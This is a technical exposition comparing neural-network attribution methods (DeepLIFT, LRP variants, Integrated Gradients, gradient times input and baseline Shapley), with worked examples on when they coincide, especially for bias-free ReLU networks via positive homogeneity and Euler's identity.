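DeepLIFT (Rescale) applies the LRP recursion to differences from the baseline. Writing $a'_i$ and $z'_j$ for the values that the baseline produces, it starts with $f(x) - f(x')$ at the output and uses

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}(a_i - a'_i)}{z_j - z'_j}\,R_j.$$

The bias appears in both $z_j$ and $z'_j$, so it cancels in their difference and absorbs no relevance. The same induction as for LRP-0, now with $R_j = (a_j - a'_j)\,c_j$, gives the DeepLIFT factor from the first section, which is the change in the activation function's output divided by the change in its input. This is Proposition 2 of Ancona and colleagues. The factor is 1 for a ReLU that is active at both the input and the baseline, 0 for one that is inactive at both, and in between for one that switches. So DeepLIFT equals gradient times (input minus baseline) whenever no ReLU switches between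 the baseline and the input.

In the example with a zero baseline, the first hidden unit goes from 0 to 3 and has a factor of 1. The second goes from $-1$ to 2, while its activation goes from 0 to 2, so its factor is $2/3$. DeepLIFT therefore gives

$$\big(2\,(2 + \tfrac43),\ 1\,(-1 + \tfrac43)\big) \approx (6.67,\ 0.33).$$

These are the same numbers that LRP gives without the bias in the denominator, but only because the bias is negative. In the first hidden layer, a zero baseline makes $z'_j = b_j$, so both methods divide by $z_j - b_j$. DeepLIFT multiplies by $\sigma(z_j) - \sigma(b_j)$ and LRP by $\sigma(z_j)$, which differ if $b_j$ is positive. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ at $x = 1$, DeepLIFT gives 1, the change in output from the baseline, and this version of LRP gives 2.

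IG also gives $(6.67, 0.33)$, and this is no accident. Take any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, $f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(z_j) + c$. Along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, each $z_j$ moves at a constant rate from $z'_j$ to its final value. The average slope of $\sigma$ on the way is then its total rise divided by the total change in its argument:

$$\int_0^1 \sigma'\big(z'_j + \alpha(z_j - z'_j)\big)\,d\alpha = \frac{\sigma(z_j) - \sigma(z'_j)}{z_j - z'_j}.$$

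The left side is the factor in IG and the right side is the factor in DeepLIFT, so the two methods agree exactly for every baseline, with smooth activation functions as well as ReLU.

With a second hidden layer the argument breaks down, because the units there no longer receive an input that changes at a constant rate. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + x_2 - 1\big)$$

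at $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline, where the output rises from 0 to 1. The argument of each ReLU goes from $-1$ to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a factor of $1/2$ for both and gives $(2 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12,\ 1 \cdot \tfrac12) = (0.5, 0.5)$. On the straight line, the inner ReLU switches on halfway. From then on the argument of the outer ReLU rises three times as fast, and it becomes positive after two thirds of the way. The gradient is $(0, 0)$ before that point and $(1, 1)$ after it, so IG gives $(0.67, 0.33)$.

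*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) aptly calls DeepLIFT a layerwise version of IG. DeepLIFT averages the slope correctly within each layer and multiplies the averages, whereas IG averages the product. Sarpong and Commey write that the two methods coincide for small input increments. This is true but weak, since all difference quotients become derivatives as the baseline approaches the input. In that limit, which *When Explanations Lie* (2019) also describes, both methods reduce to gradient times (input minus baseline).

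Since DeepLIFT multiplies averages layer by layer, its result can depend on how someone built the network. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated this with two networks that compute the same function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At $(3, 1)$ with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for the first network and $(2, -1)$ for the second. LRP without the bias in the denominator gives the same scores. IG gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both networks, and LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator gives $(3, -1)$ for both. Sarpong and Commey's comparison table lists DeepLIFT (Rescale) as independent of the implementation, which this example shows is wrong. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) correctly says that equivalent networks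 can get different scores.

Ancona and colleagues concluded from experiments that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation of IG and faster to compute. They summed each method's attributions over random sets of features and measured how well the sums correlated with the change in output when those features were set to zero. DeepLIFT and IG did about equally well on image classifiers and a simple text classifier. The two methods diverged on an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations together. Similar scores on this test are weaker evidence of agreement than a direct comparison of the attributions, because two different sets of attributions can predict these changes equally well.

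Max-pooling is also a problem for DeepLIFT because the unit with the largest activation may change between baseline and input. Suppose two activations go from $(3, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$, so their maximum falls from 3 to 2. Ancona and colleagues, following the public DeepLIFT code of 2017, use the ordinary gradient of the maximum. This attributes $+2$ to the second unit and 0 to the first, but the output changed by $-1$, so completeness fails. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a rule that restores completeness by attributing $-1$ to the second unit, even though its activation rose.

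The equality between DeepLIFT and IG also depends on which DeepLIFT rule the software applies. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* notes that version 0.6.6 of the DeepLIFT package used the Rescale rule only on convolutional layers. On fully connected layers, the default was RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and isn't covered by the equality.

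### Changes that break the identity

The stabiliser in LRP-epsilon shrinks attributions as it does in a linear model, by a factor of $z/(z + \varepsilon)$ at each active ReLU. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this factor is 0.99 at $z = 1$ but only 0.5 at $z = 0.01$, so the stabiliser mostly suppresses weakly active units. The shrinkage compounds with depth, so fifty layers with $z = 1$ everywhere would reduce the attributions to about 61% of gradient times input. As $\varepsilon$ grows very large, the attributions approach zero.

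A small $\varepsilon$ can matter in practice. Bassi and colleagues train image classifiers to ignore the background by penalising any relevance that falls on it. They report that this works stably on very deep networks with LRP-epsilon heatmaps, using $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but not with gradient times input. They say the difference arises because $\varepsilon$ removes noise from the heatmaps.

Two other popular rules change the shares themselves. LRP-gamma multiplies every positive contribution by $1 + \gamma$ before computing the shares. The alpha-beta rule computes shares separately for the positive and negative contributions, then weights the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative ones by $-\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. (Bach and colleagues use the opposite sign for $\beta$, so their condition is $\alpha + \beta = 1$.) In the example, the first hidden unit received contributions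 of 4 and $-1$. LRP-0 passes on its relevance of 3 as 4 and $-1$, but the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ passes it on as 6 and $-3$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, $x_1$ gets all 3 and the negative contribution of $x_2$ disappears.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that LRP-gamma approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$ as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. At $\gamma = 0$, it equals gradient times input. The table gives the results for the example network. The last two rows treat the bias as an extra input.

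| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 6.67 | 0.33 | 7 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) from zero | 6.67 | 0.33 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 6.67 | 0.33 | 7 |
| LRP-epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 4.96 | 0.51 | 5.47 |
| LRP-gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 6.63 | 1.17 | 7.80 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 5.67 | 1.33 | 7 |

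Each of these rules leaves open how to treat the bias, and Koenen and Wright found that software packages treat it differently for the alpha-beta rule. Two programs can therefore give different relevance scores for the same network, even with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The identity fails for the sigmoid and the softplus function $\ln(1 + e^z)$. Neither is zero at $z = 0$, so $\sigma(z)/z$ grows without bound in magnitude as $z$ approaches 0. At $z = 0.01$ this factor is about 50 for the sigmoid and 70 for softplus, while their slopes are about 0.25 and 0.50. At $z = -0.01$ the factors are about as large but negative. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-epsilon failed to produce meaningful attributions on digit classifiers with these activations, because a few features received most of the relevance. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because it divides the change in the activation's output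 from its baseline value by the change in its input.

The hyperbolic tangent is zero at zero, so its factor $\tanh(z)/z$ stays between 0 and 1. In a network without biases, a zero input makes every $z'_j$ and every activation zero. The DeepLIFT factor then becomes $\sigma(z_j)/z_j$, which is also the LRP factor. This equality is the second part of Proposition 3, and it holds for any activation function that is zero at zero. The gradient's factor, however, is $1 - \tanh^2(z)$. For $f(x) = \tanh(x)$ at $x = 2$, LRP-0 and DeepLIFT give 0.96, while gradient times input gives 0.14. With a bias, LRP and DeepLIFT can also differ. For $\tanh(x + 1)$ at $x = 1$, LRP-0 gives 0.48 and DeepLIFT gives 0.20.

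If the activation is ReLU and there are no biases, both parts of the proposition apply, so LRP-0, DeepLIFT from zero and gradient times input are equal at any depth. The next section explains why IG from zero also equals them.

Trained networks usually have biases, and Shrikumar and colleagues gave this as the reason DeepLIFT did better than gradient times input in their 2016 tests. In one test, a convolutional network had to detect two DNA patterns that occur together in a 200-letter sequence. The network used PReLU, a leaky ReLU with a learned slope, so LRP-0 would have given the same result as gradient times input. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns, but gradient times input misses one.

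### Putting gradients and LRP rules in one framework

Ancona and colleagues' framework changes one factor per activation function, so it cannot express the alpha-beta rule, which needs separate factors for the positive and negative contributions to a unit. More recent work covers both kinds of rule.

Binder and colleagues write LRP as a product of matrices, one per layer, just as the chain rule writes the gradient as a product of Jacobian matrices. Each entry is the share of a unit's relevance that goes to one of its inputs. Under LRP-0 these shares can be arbitrarily large. For example, if a unit's two inputs contribute 100 and $-99$, the total is 1, so their shares are 100 and $-99$. Under the alpha-beta rule the positive shares can never add up to more than $1 + \beta$, nor the negative ones to less than $-\beta$. The limits on alpha-beta attributions therefore do not depend on the size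 of the weights, unlike those for gradients and LRP-epsilon. Binder and colleagues argue that this explains an earlier observation that some LRP heatmaps change little when random weights replace a network's trained ones.

*Playing the Network Backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes gradients and the alpha-beta family as the outcomes of two games between two players. Both games start at the output unit and move down through the network. In the game for gradients, the player whose turn it is decides at each unit whether to stop or continue. A player who continues receives the unit's bias as a payoff, and the game moves to a random unit in the layer below, with probability proportional to the absolute value of the connecting weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. At each step, the game multiplies later payoffs by the sum of the absolute values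 of the weights into the unit.

With best play, a player continues exactly at the active units, because continuing is worth $z_j$ and stopping is worth zero. The probability of a path times its multipliers is then the product of the absolute weights along it, and the number of turn changes gives the sign. Summing these signed products over all paths from the output to feature $i$ gives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, by the chain rule. Multiplying this derivative by $x_i$ gives gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 by the identity for ReLU networks.

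In the other game, the players choose the next unit themselves and receive a bonus for randomising. The payoffs are logarithms of the contributions $w_{ji}a_i$, with positive and negative contributions treated separately. When the bonus has its standard strength, the best strategy picks each unit with a probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff, and so proportional to its contribution. The alpha-beta rule shares relevance in the same proportions. The bias and the stabiliser are exits from the game, with payoffs of $\log |b_j|$ and $\log \varepsilon$, and relevance assigned to an exit never reaches a feature.

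The two rules still differ when expressed as games, and the difference is in how a path moves down from a unit. The first game uses the weights alone, while the second uses the weights times the activations, normalised separately for each sign. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a network's architecture does not single out one game and that other games might offer different insights.

They also use the framework to design new rules, for example by weakening the bonus so that relevance concentrates on the strongest paths. They tuned one variant to highlight the labelled object. On VGG-16, a ReLU image classifier, this variant scored 0.685 on a measure of how much attribution falls on that object, compared with 0.613 for LRP-epsilon. LRP-epsilon was better at identifying pixels whose removal lowers the classifier's score.

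## Positive homogeneity and the zero baseline

On a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0, DeepLIFT from a zero baseline and gradient times input give the same attributions. IG from a zero baseline does too, because multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If we double every input, for example, the weighted sums in the first layer double, no ReLU switches on or off, and the layer's activations double. The same happens in every later layer, so the output doubles.

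A function is positively homogeneous of degree $k$ if

$$f(ax) = a^k f(x) \qquad\text{for every } a > 0.$$

A bias-free ReLU network has degree 1. The product $x_1x_2$ has degree 2, because doubling both factors quadruples it.

### Euler's identity

Hold $x$ fixed and differentiate both sides of the definition with respect to $a$. By the chain rule, the left side gives $\sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the point $ax$, and the right side gives $k a^{k-1} f(x)$. Setting $a = 1$ yields Euler's identity:

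$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = k\,f(x).$$

The gradient-times-input attributions therefore sum to $k$ times the output. For $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, they sum to $6 + 6 = 12$, twice the output of 6.

The converse is also true. If the identity holds at every input, the function $g(a) = f(ax)$ satisfies $a\,g'(a) = k\,g(a)$. The only solutions are multiples of $a^k$, so $f$ has degree $k$. Gradient times input therefore sums to $f(x)$ at every input only if $f$ has degree 1.

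### Integrated Gradients at degree k

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, used homogeneity to solve the IG integral exactly. Differentiating $f(ax) = a^k f(x)$ with respect to $x_i$ and dividing by $a$ gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(ax) = a^{k-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

With a zero baseline, the points on IG's straight line are $\alpha x$, so

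$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\,x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For a function that is positively homogeneous of degree $k$, IG from zero equals gradient times input divided by $k$. At degree 1 the two are equal, because the gradient is the same all the way from zero to the input and averaging it changes nothing. In a bias-free ReLU network, the linear regions are cones with their tips at zero, so the line from zero to $x$ stays in the region that contains $x$.

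For $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, the IG attributions are $(3,3)$, half of gradient times input. Each layer of squared ReLUs doubles the degree, so a bias-free network with three such layers has degree 8, and its IG attributions are one eighth of gradient times input.

The whole function must have a single degree, though. In $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the first term has degree 2 and the second has degree 1. At $(2,3,4)$, gradient times input gives $(6,6,4)$ and IG gives $(3,3,4)$, so $x_3$ ranks last under gradient times input but first under IG.

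Hesse and colleagues prove that gradient times input equals IG from zero if the model $f$ is positively homogeneous of degree 1. If the two are equal at every input, gradient times input must sum to $f(x) - f(0)$, as IG does, so $f(x) - f(0)$ has degree 1 by the converse of Euler's identity. Adding a constant to the output changes neither method's attributions, so $f(0)$ need not be zero.

This also means that a network with smooth activations can satisfy the equality everywhere only if it computes a linear function plus a constant. Let $h(x) = f(x) - f(0)$, and suppose $h$ is positively homogeneous of degree 1 and differentiable at zero. Its rate of change at zero in the direction $x$ is $h(x)$, because $h(tx)/t = h(x)$ for every $t > 0$. The rate of change of a differentiable function is linear in the direction, so $h$ is linear.

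The equality means that one gradient evaluation replaces the many that IG normally needs. This is most useful when a training procedure needs attributions at every step, for example to penalise a network for relying on unwanted features. Hesse and colleagues tested this on a US health survey, predicting ten-year survival from 118 features with only 100 people in each training set. They added a penalty that concentrates the attributions on a few features. Gradient times input on a bias-free network worked better than the other attribution methods that need only one gradient. Expected Gradients, a version of IG that samples its baselines from the data, needed about 32 samples per step to match it and did slightly better with more.

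### The same formula in finance

Banks hold capital against losses and use Euler's identity to divide it among their business units. Each unit's share is its size times the derivative of the total risk with respect to that size, which is gradient times input. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) shows that these shares add up to the total exactly when the risk measure is homogeneous of degree 1. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (Scaringi and Bianchetti, 2025) describes this "Euler allocation" as the degree-one case of the Aumann-Shapley method, which is what IG is called in cost sharing.

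Suppose risk is the standard deviation of profits, and two independent units have standard deviations of 3 and 4. Their combined profit has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The function $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ is homogeneous of degree 1, so gradient times input and IG from zero both give $(1.8,\ 3.2)$. Baseline Shapley gives $(2, 3)$, so homogeneity alone does not make the Shapley value agree with them.

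Occlusion gives $(1, 2)$, which accounts for only 3 of the 5. Tasche proves that for smooth risk measures that are homogeneous of degree 1 and reward diversification, occlusion never gives a unit more than its Euler share.

### Which layers preserve degree one

If two functions have degree 1, so do their sum and their composition. We can therefore check a network one layer at a time.

| Layer | Preserves degree 1? | Reason |
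|---|---|---|
| Linear or convolutional, without bias | Yes | Weighted sums scale with their inputs |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Yes | Positive scaling does not change signs |
| Average pooling | Yes | An average is a weighted sum |
| Max pooling | Yes | The largest value stays the largest |
| Skip connection | Yes | It adds two functions of degree 1 |
| Bias | No | It stays fixed while the inputs scale |
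| Batch normalisation | No | Its shift acts as a bias |
| Sigmoid, tanh, GELU | No | Their slope changes with the size of the input |
| Softmax | No | Its outputs always add up to 1 |

Hesse and colleagues prove the positive cases and conclude that removing the biases from networks such as the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG makes them homogeneous.

Few activation functions are positively homogeneous of degree 1. In *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks*, Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer (2023) prove that if every bias-free network using a given continuous activation function has degree 1, that function must be a straight line through the origin on each side of zero. LRP-0 equals gradient times input only if the activation function has this same shape. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*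 (2026) classifies all 21 scalar activation functions in the software library JAX. Only the identity, ReLU and leaky ReLU have degree 1, which excludes even ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6.

Batch normalisation is easy to overlook because its shift comes from two places. In a trained network it computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{s} + \beta = \frac{\gamma}{s}\,z + \Big(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{s}\Big),$$

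where $\mu$ and $s$ are a mean and a standard deviation stored during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The factor $\gamma/s$ does no harm, but the term in brackets is a bias. Setting $\beta$ to zero leaves $-\gamma\mu/s$ in place, so deleting every parameter labelled "bias" does not make the network homogeneous.

### Choosing the logit as the target

A classifier computes one score per class, the logit $z_j$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_j$. In a bias-free network each logit is positively homogeneous of degree 1, but the probabilities are not. At zero input all logits are zero, so every class gets the same nonzero probability.

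Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give the derivative of softmax. The derivative of $p_c$ with respect to $z_j$ is $p_c(1 - p_c)$ if $j = c$ and $-p_c p_j$ otherwise. Combining this with Euler's identity for the logits gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\Big(z_c - \sum_j p_j z_j\Big).$$

As the network becomes certain of class $c$, the expression in brackets goes to zero. This is why gradient times input captured so little of the change in probability in the earlier logistic regression example.

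Lerma and Lucas nevertheless prefer probabilities in general, especially for IG, because adding the same function $t(x)$ to every logit changes the logit attributions but not the probabilities. With $t = 5x_3$, for example, feature 3 gains an attribution of $5x_3$. Explaining the difference between two logits solves this problem, since $t$ cancels. The difference also has degree 1, and it equals the log odds between the two classes.

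*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) found that, on a ResNet-50 image classifier, computing attributions after the softmax lowered the scores of almost every method, where the score measures how well attributions predict the effect of deleting one patch of an image. This is evidence for using logits in practice, but it does not resolve the objection about $t$.

### What zero means for an image

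Image software usually subtracts the average pixel value of the training data and divides by the standard deviation before the image reaches the network. An all-zero input is then a uniform image in the average colour, not a black one. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.225, a black pixel enters the network as $-2$. A pixel of average brightness enters as 0, so its attribution is zero.

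The equality between gradient times input and IG holds only for the normalised values. In terms of the raw brightness $p$, a first-layer weight $w$ contributes $w(p - 0.45)/0.225$, which includes a constant bias of $-2w$. For example, if a single ReLU receives one normalised pixel with $p = 0.9$, its input and output are both 2. Multiplying the gradient with respect to $p$ by $p$ gives 4, whereas IG from a black pixel ($p = 0$) gives 2.

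### Restoring the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, applied Euler's identity to ReLU networks with biases. If we scale the inputs and all the biases $b_j$ by the same positive number, every weighted sum scales with them, so the output has degree 1 in the inputs and biases together. Euler's identity then splits the output into the same two parts as in the previous section, the total of gradient times input and the sum of each bias times its derivative. This is the full-gradient decomposition. Its second part is the gap between the output and the total of gradient times input, and subtracting $f(0)$ from it gives the gap in completeness relative to a zero baseline. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the identity numerically and found errors of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

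In the example network from the previous section, the only bias contributed $-2$ to the output at $(2,1)$. If we remove it, both hidden units stay active and the gradient does not change, but the output rises from 7 to 9. Gradient times input, LRP-0 and IG then all give $(8,1)$.

Srinivas and Fleuret apply the decomposition to the earlier example of a flat slope, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. It assigns the whole output to the outer constant and nothing to the feature, whereas IG from zero assigns all of it to the feature. The decomposition needs no baseline, but a user learns little from it about what the feature did.

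The biases include the shifts in batch normalisation, which Srinivas and Fleuret found were often much larger than the explicit biases. They also extend the identity to smooth activation functions by treating $\sigma(z) - z\,\sigma'(z)$, which is zero for ReLU, as a further bias at each unit.

A convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position, so multiplying the bias by the derivative at each position gives a map of the bias's contributions, which FullGrad enlarges to the size of the image. FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each map before adding the maps to gradient times input, so the resulting heatmap no longer adds up to the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that pass the biases' share on to the input features.

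Gradient times input can add up to the right total at an input and still differ from IG there. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At $(1.5, 1.5)$ the output is 6. Gradient times input gives $(4.5, 1.5)$ and IG from zero gives $(2.5, 3.5)$. Both add up to 6, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The line from zero to this input crosses from one linear region into another, which cannot happen in a bias-free ReLU network.

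They use this example to criticise IG. At $(4,4)$, in the same linear region, IG gives $(10, 6)$ and now ranks $x_1$ first. They prove that no method that assigns one number to each feature can in general be complete and also depend only on the linear region, because an affine function of $n$ features has $n$ weights and a constant, one more number than the method assigns. This result does not apply to bias-free ReLU networks, because their constant is always zero.

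### Moving the baseline

A single ReLU shows that the zero baseline matters. Let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with the baseline at $-1$ and the input at $1$. The slope at the input is 1 and the feature moves by 2, so gradient times (input minus baseline) is 2. IG is 1, because the slope is zero over the first half of the path. In terms of the distance from the baseline, $u = x + 1$, the function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1)$, so moving the baseline has introduced a bias.

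In a network of degree 1, the gradient is the same at every positive multiple of the input, so any such multiple can serve as a nonzero baseline. For an image, this could be a lower-contrast copy.

The two methods also agree if the input is close enough to the baseline, even in a network with biases. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) proves that near any point $p$, a ReLU network equals its value at $p$ plus a bias-free network, positively homogeneous of degree 1, applied to the displacement from $p$. A unit whose weighted sum is not zero at $p$ stays on or off for small moves, so its output changes linearly or stays at zero. A unit whose sum is zero at $p$ acts as a ReLU without a bias.

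With $p$ as the baseline, gradient times (input minus baseline) equals IG throughout this neighbourhood. For the single ReLU with its baseline at $-1$, the neighbourhood ends at $x = 0$. In a large network the neighbourhood is probably tiny, because some unit is almost always close to switching.

### What the condition costs

A homogeneous network must output zero at zero input. If a bias-free network predicts a disease from features with mean zero, it gives a patient who is average on every feature a 50% risk, however rare the disease is. Adding a single bias at the output fixes this without affecting the equality between the attributions, but hidden biases are harder to replace.

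*Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves that a bias-free ReLU network of any depth with a single input feature has only two slopes, one on each side of zero. Such a network cannot represent a risk that is flat until age 60 and rises afterwards, unless age is coded so that 60 becomes zero.

With more features, Bamberger and colleagues show that bias-free ReLU networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function of degree 1, with an error as small as we like relative to the size of the input. They first fit an ordinary network to inputs whose absolute values add up to 1. They then multiply each bias by $|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|$, which a layer of ReLUs can compute because $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. The resulting network has degree 1, and its outputs are unchanged on the inputs used for the fit.

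A bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot represent every positively homogeneous function of degree 1. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, the difference $f(x) - f(-x)$ is linear for any such network $f$. The function that returns the middle value of $x_1$, $x_2$ and 0 is positively homogeneous of degree 1, but its difference is not linear.

A bias-free network can therefore learn complicated distinctions among inputs of the same overall size, but reducing an image's contrast multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, so the predicted class stays the same. Hesse and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and in their tests a bias-free AlexNet kept its accuracy at low contrast while the ordinary one lost much of it. They also say that the output after softmax is invariant, which is true of the predicted class but not of the probabilities. Logits of 2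 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and halving the contrast lowers it to 0.73. Ignoring contrast may be welcome for photographs, but brightness in a CT scan measures tissue density, and a diagnosis can depend on it.

Sometimes the data can substitute for the missing biases. In the health survey, each attribute was one-hot encoded, with a separate column of zeros and ones for each category. If an attribute's columns cover all its categories, they always add up to 1, and the first layer can use that sum as a bias. This may be one reason removing the biases hardly changed the accuracy of the model that Hesse and colleagues trained without a penalty. The attributions to those columns would then include the effect of that bias.

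*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) warns that deleting the biases after training destroys most modern classifiers, so the biases have to shrink gradually during training, or the network needs retraining without them. Hesse and colleagues trained bias-free image classifiers from the start and lost little accuracy. Attributions from a bias-free network explain only that network, which may rely on different features from the one it replaces.

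## When gradient, relevance and Shapley attributions all agree at once

For a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input, LRP-0, DeepLIFT and IG give the same attributions, provided the baseline is zero. Baseline Shapley can still differ because the other four methods depend only on the network's behavior along the line from zero to the input, while baseline Shapley also uses outputs at points off that line, where some features have their actual values and the rest are zero. Hesse and colleagues correctly describe homogeneity as a more general condition than linearity for making IG equal gradient times input, but homogeneity does not make occlusion and the Shapley value agree, as linearity does.

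### Shapley values on a network without biases

With its bias removed, the earlier example network is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

At $(2,1)$ the output is 9, and the gradient, relevance and path methods all give $(8,1)$. Baseline Shapley requires the output for each of the four subsets of the two features. The last column shows $4x_1 + x_2$, the linear function that the network computes near the input.

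| Features present | Point | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Output | $4x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $(2,0)$ | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| $x_2$ | $(0,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| both | $(2,1)$ | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Averaging over the two orderings gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(8-0) + (9-2)\big] = 7.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(2-0) + (9-8)\big] = 1.5.$$

The last two columns differ only at $(0,1)$. There the first unit's weighted sum is $-1$, so the unit is off. If the unit were linear, it would contribute $-1$ and the output would be 1 instead of 2. Half of this difference moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Occluding $x_1$ uses the same point with full weight, so occlusion gives $(7,1)$.

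Gradient times input and baseline Shapley can disagree even for a single ReLU. For $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3,1)$, the output is 2 and gradient times input is $(3,-1)$. The outputs at $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are 0, 3 and 0, so baseline Shapley gives $(2.5, -0.5)$. The two differ because Shapley also uses the output at $(0,1)$, where the unit is off, even though it is on along the straight line from zero to the input.

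The usual axioms do not determine which answer is better. Hesse and colleagues show that gradient times input on a bias-free network satisfies all six axioms that they take from Sundararajan and colleagues, including completeness, linearity and symmetry. Baseline Shapley also satisfies all six. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore use further axioms to distinguish IG from baseline Shapley. One is demand monotonicity, which says that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature should not lower its attribution. IG violates this on $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which a bias-free network can compute as $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. When the input changes from $(1,3)$ to $(4,3)$, IG lowers the attribution of $x_1$ from 1 to 0, while baseline Shapley raises it from 0.5 to 1.5.

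IG satisfies another axiom, proportionality, that baseline Shapley violates. The axiom applies to functions of the sum of the features and requires attributions computed with a zero baseline to be proportional to the feature values. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, IG gives $(180, 36)$, a ratio of 5 to 1, and baseline Shapley gives $(170, 46)$.

Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the methods on $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(5,1)$, but they print $(2.5, -1.5)$ for baseline Shapley. By their own definition the value is $(0.5, 0.5)$, because the minimum is zero whenever either feature is zero. Their numbers would be right if an absent feature dropped out of the minimum, so that $x_1$ alone gave 5 and $x_2$ alone gave 1.

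### Conditions on the line and on the box

At a single input, IG equals gradient times (input minus baseline) if the gradient is constant along the line between baseline and input. A ReLU network meets this condition if the line stays inside one linear region.

Gradient times input and IG can differ even when the output is affine along the line from the baseline to the input. An affine output guarantees only that the two methods' attributions have the same total. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1)$ is zero everywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$, but its gradient is $(0,0)$ on the first half and $(1,-1)$ on the second. Gradient times input is therefore $(2,-2)$, while IG is $(1,-1)$, and both sum to zero.

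For a ReLU network, two forward passes, one at the baseline and one at the input, can confirm that the gradient is constant between them. The inputs that produce a given pattern of on and off ReLUs form a convex set, so if every ReLU has the same state at the baseline and the input, it also has that state at every point between them. DeepLIFT then also agrees with the other two methods, because no unit switches.

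Baseline Shapley and occlusion need a condition on a larger set, the box of all points where each feature lies between its baseline value and its actual value. The line from baseline to input is a diagonal of this box, and the Shapley value uses the outputs at its corners. If $f$ is affine on the whole box with weights $w_i$, the proof for linear models applies there, so gradient times (input minus baseline), IG, occlusion and baseline Shapley all give $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

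For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3,1)$ fails this condition with a zero baseline but meets it with the baseline $(2,0)$. In the new box, $x_1$ is at least 2 and $x_2$ is at most 1, so the unit is always on and all four methods give $(1,-1)$.

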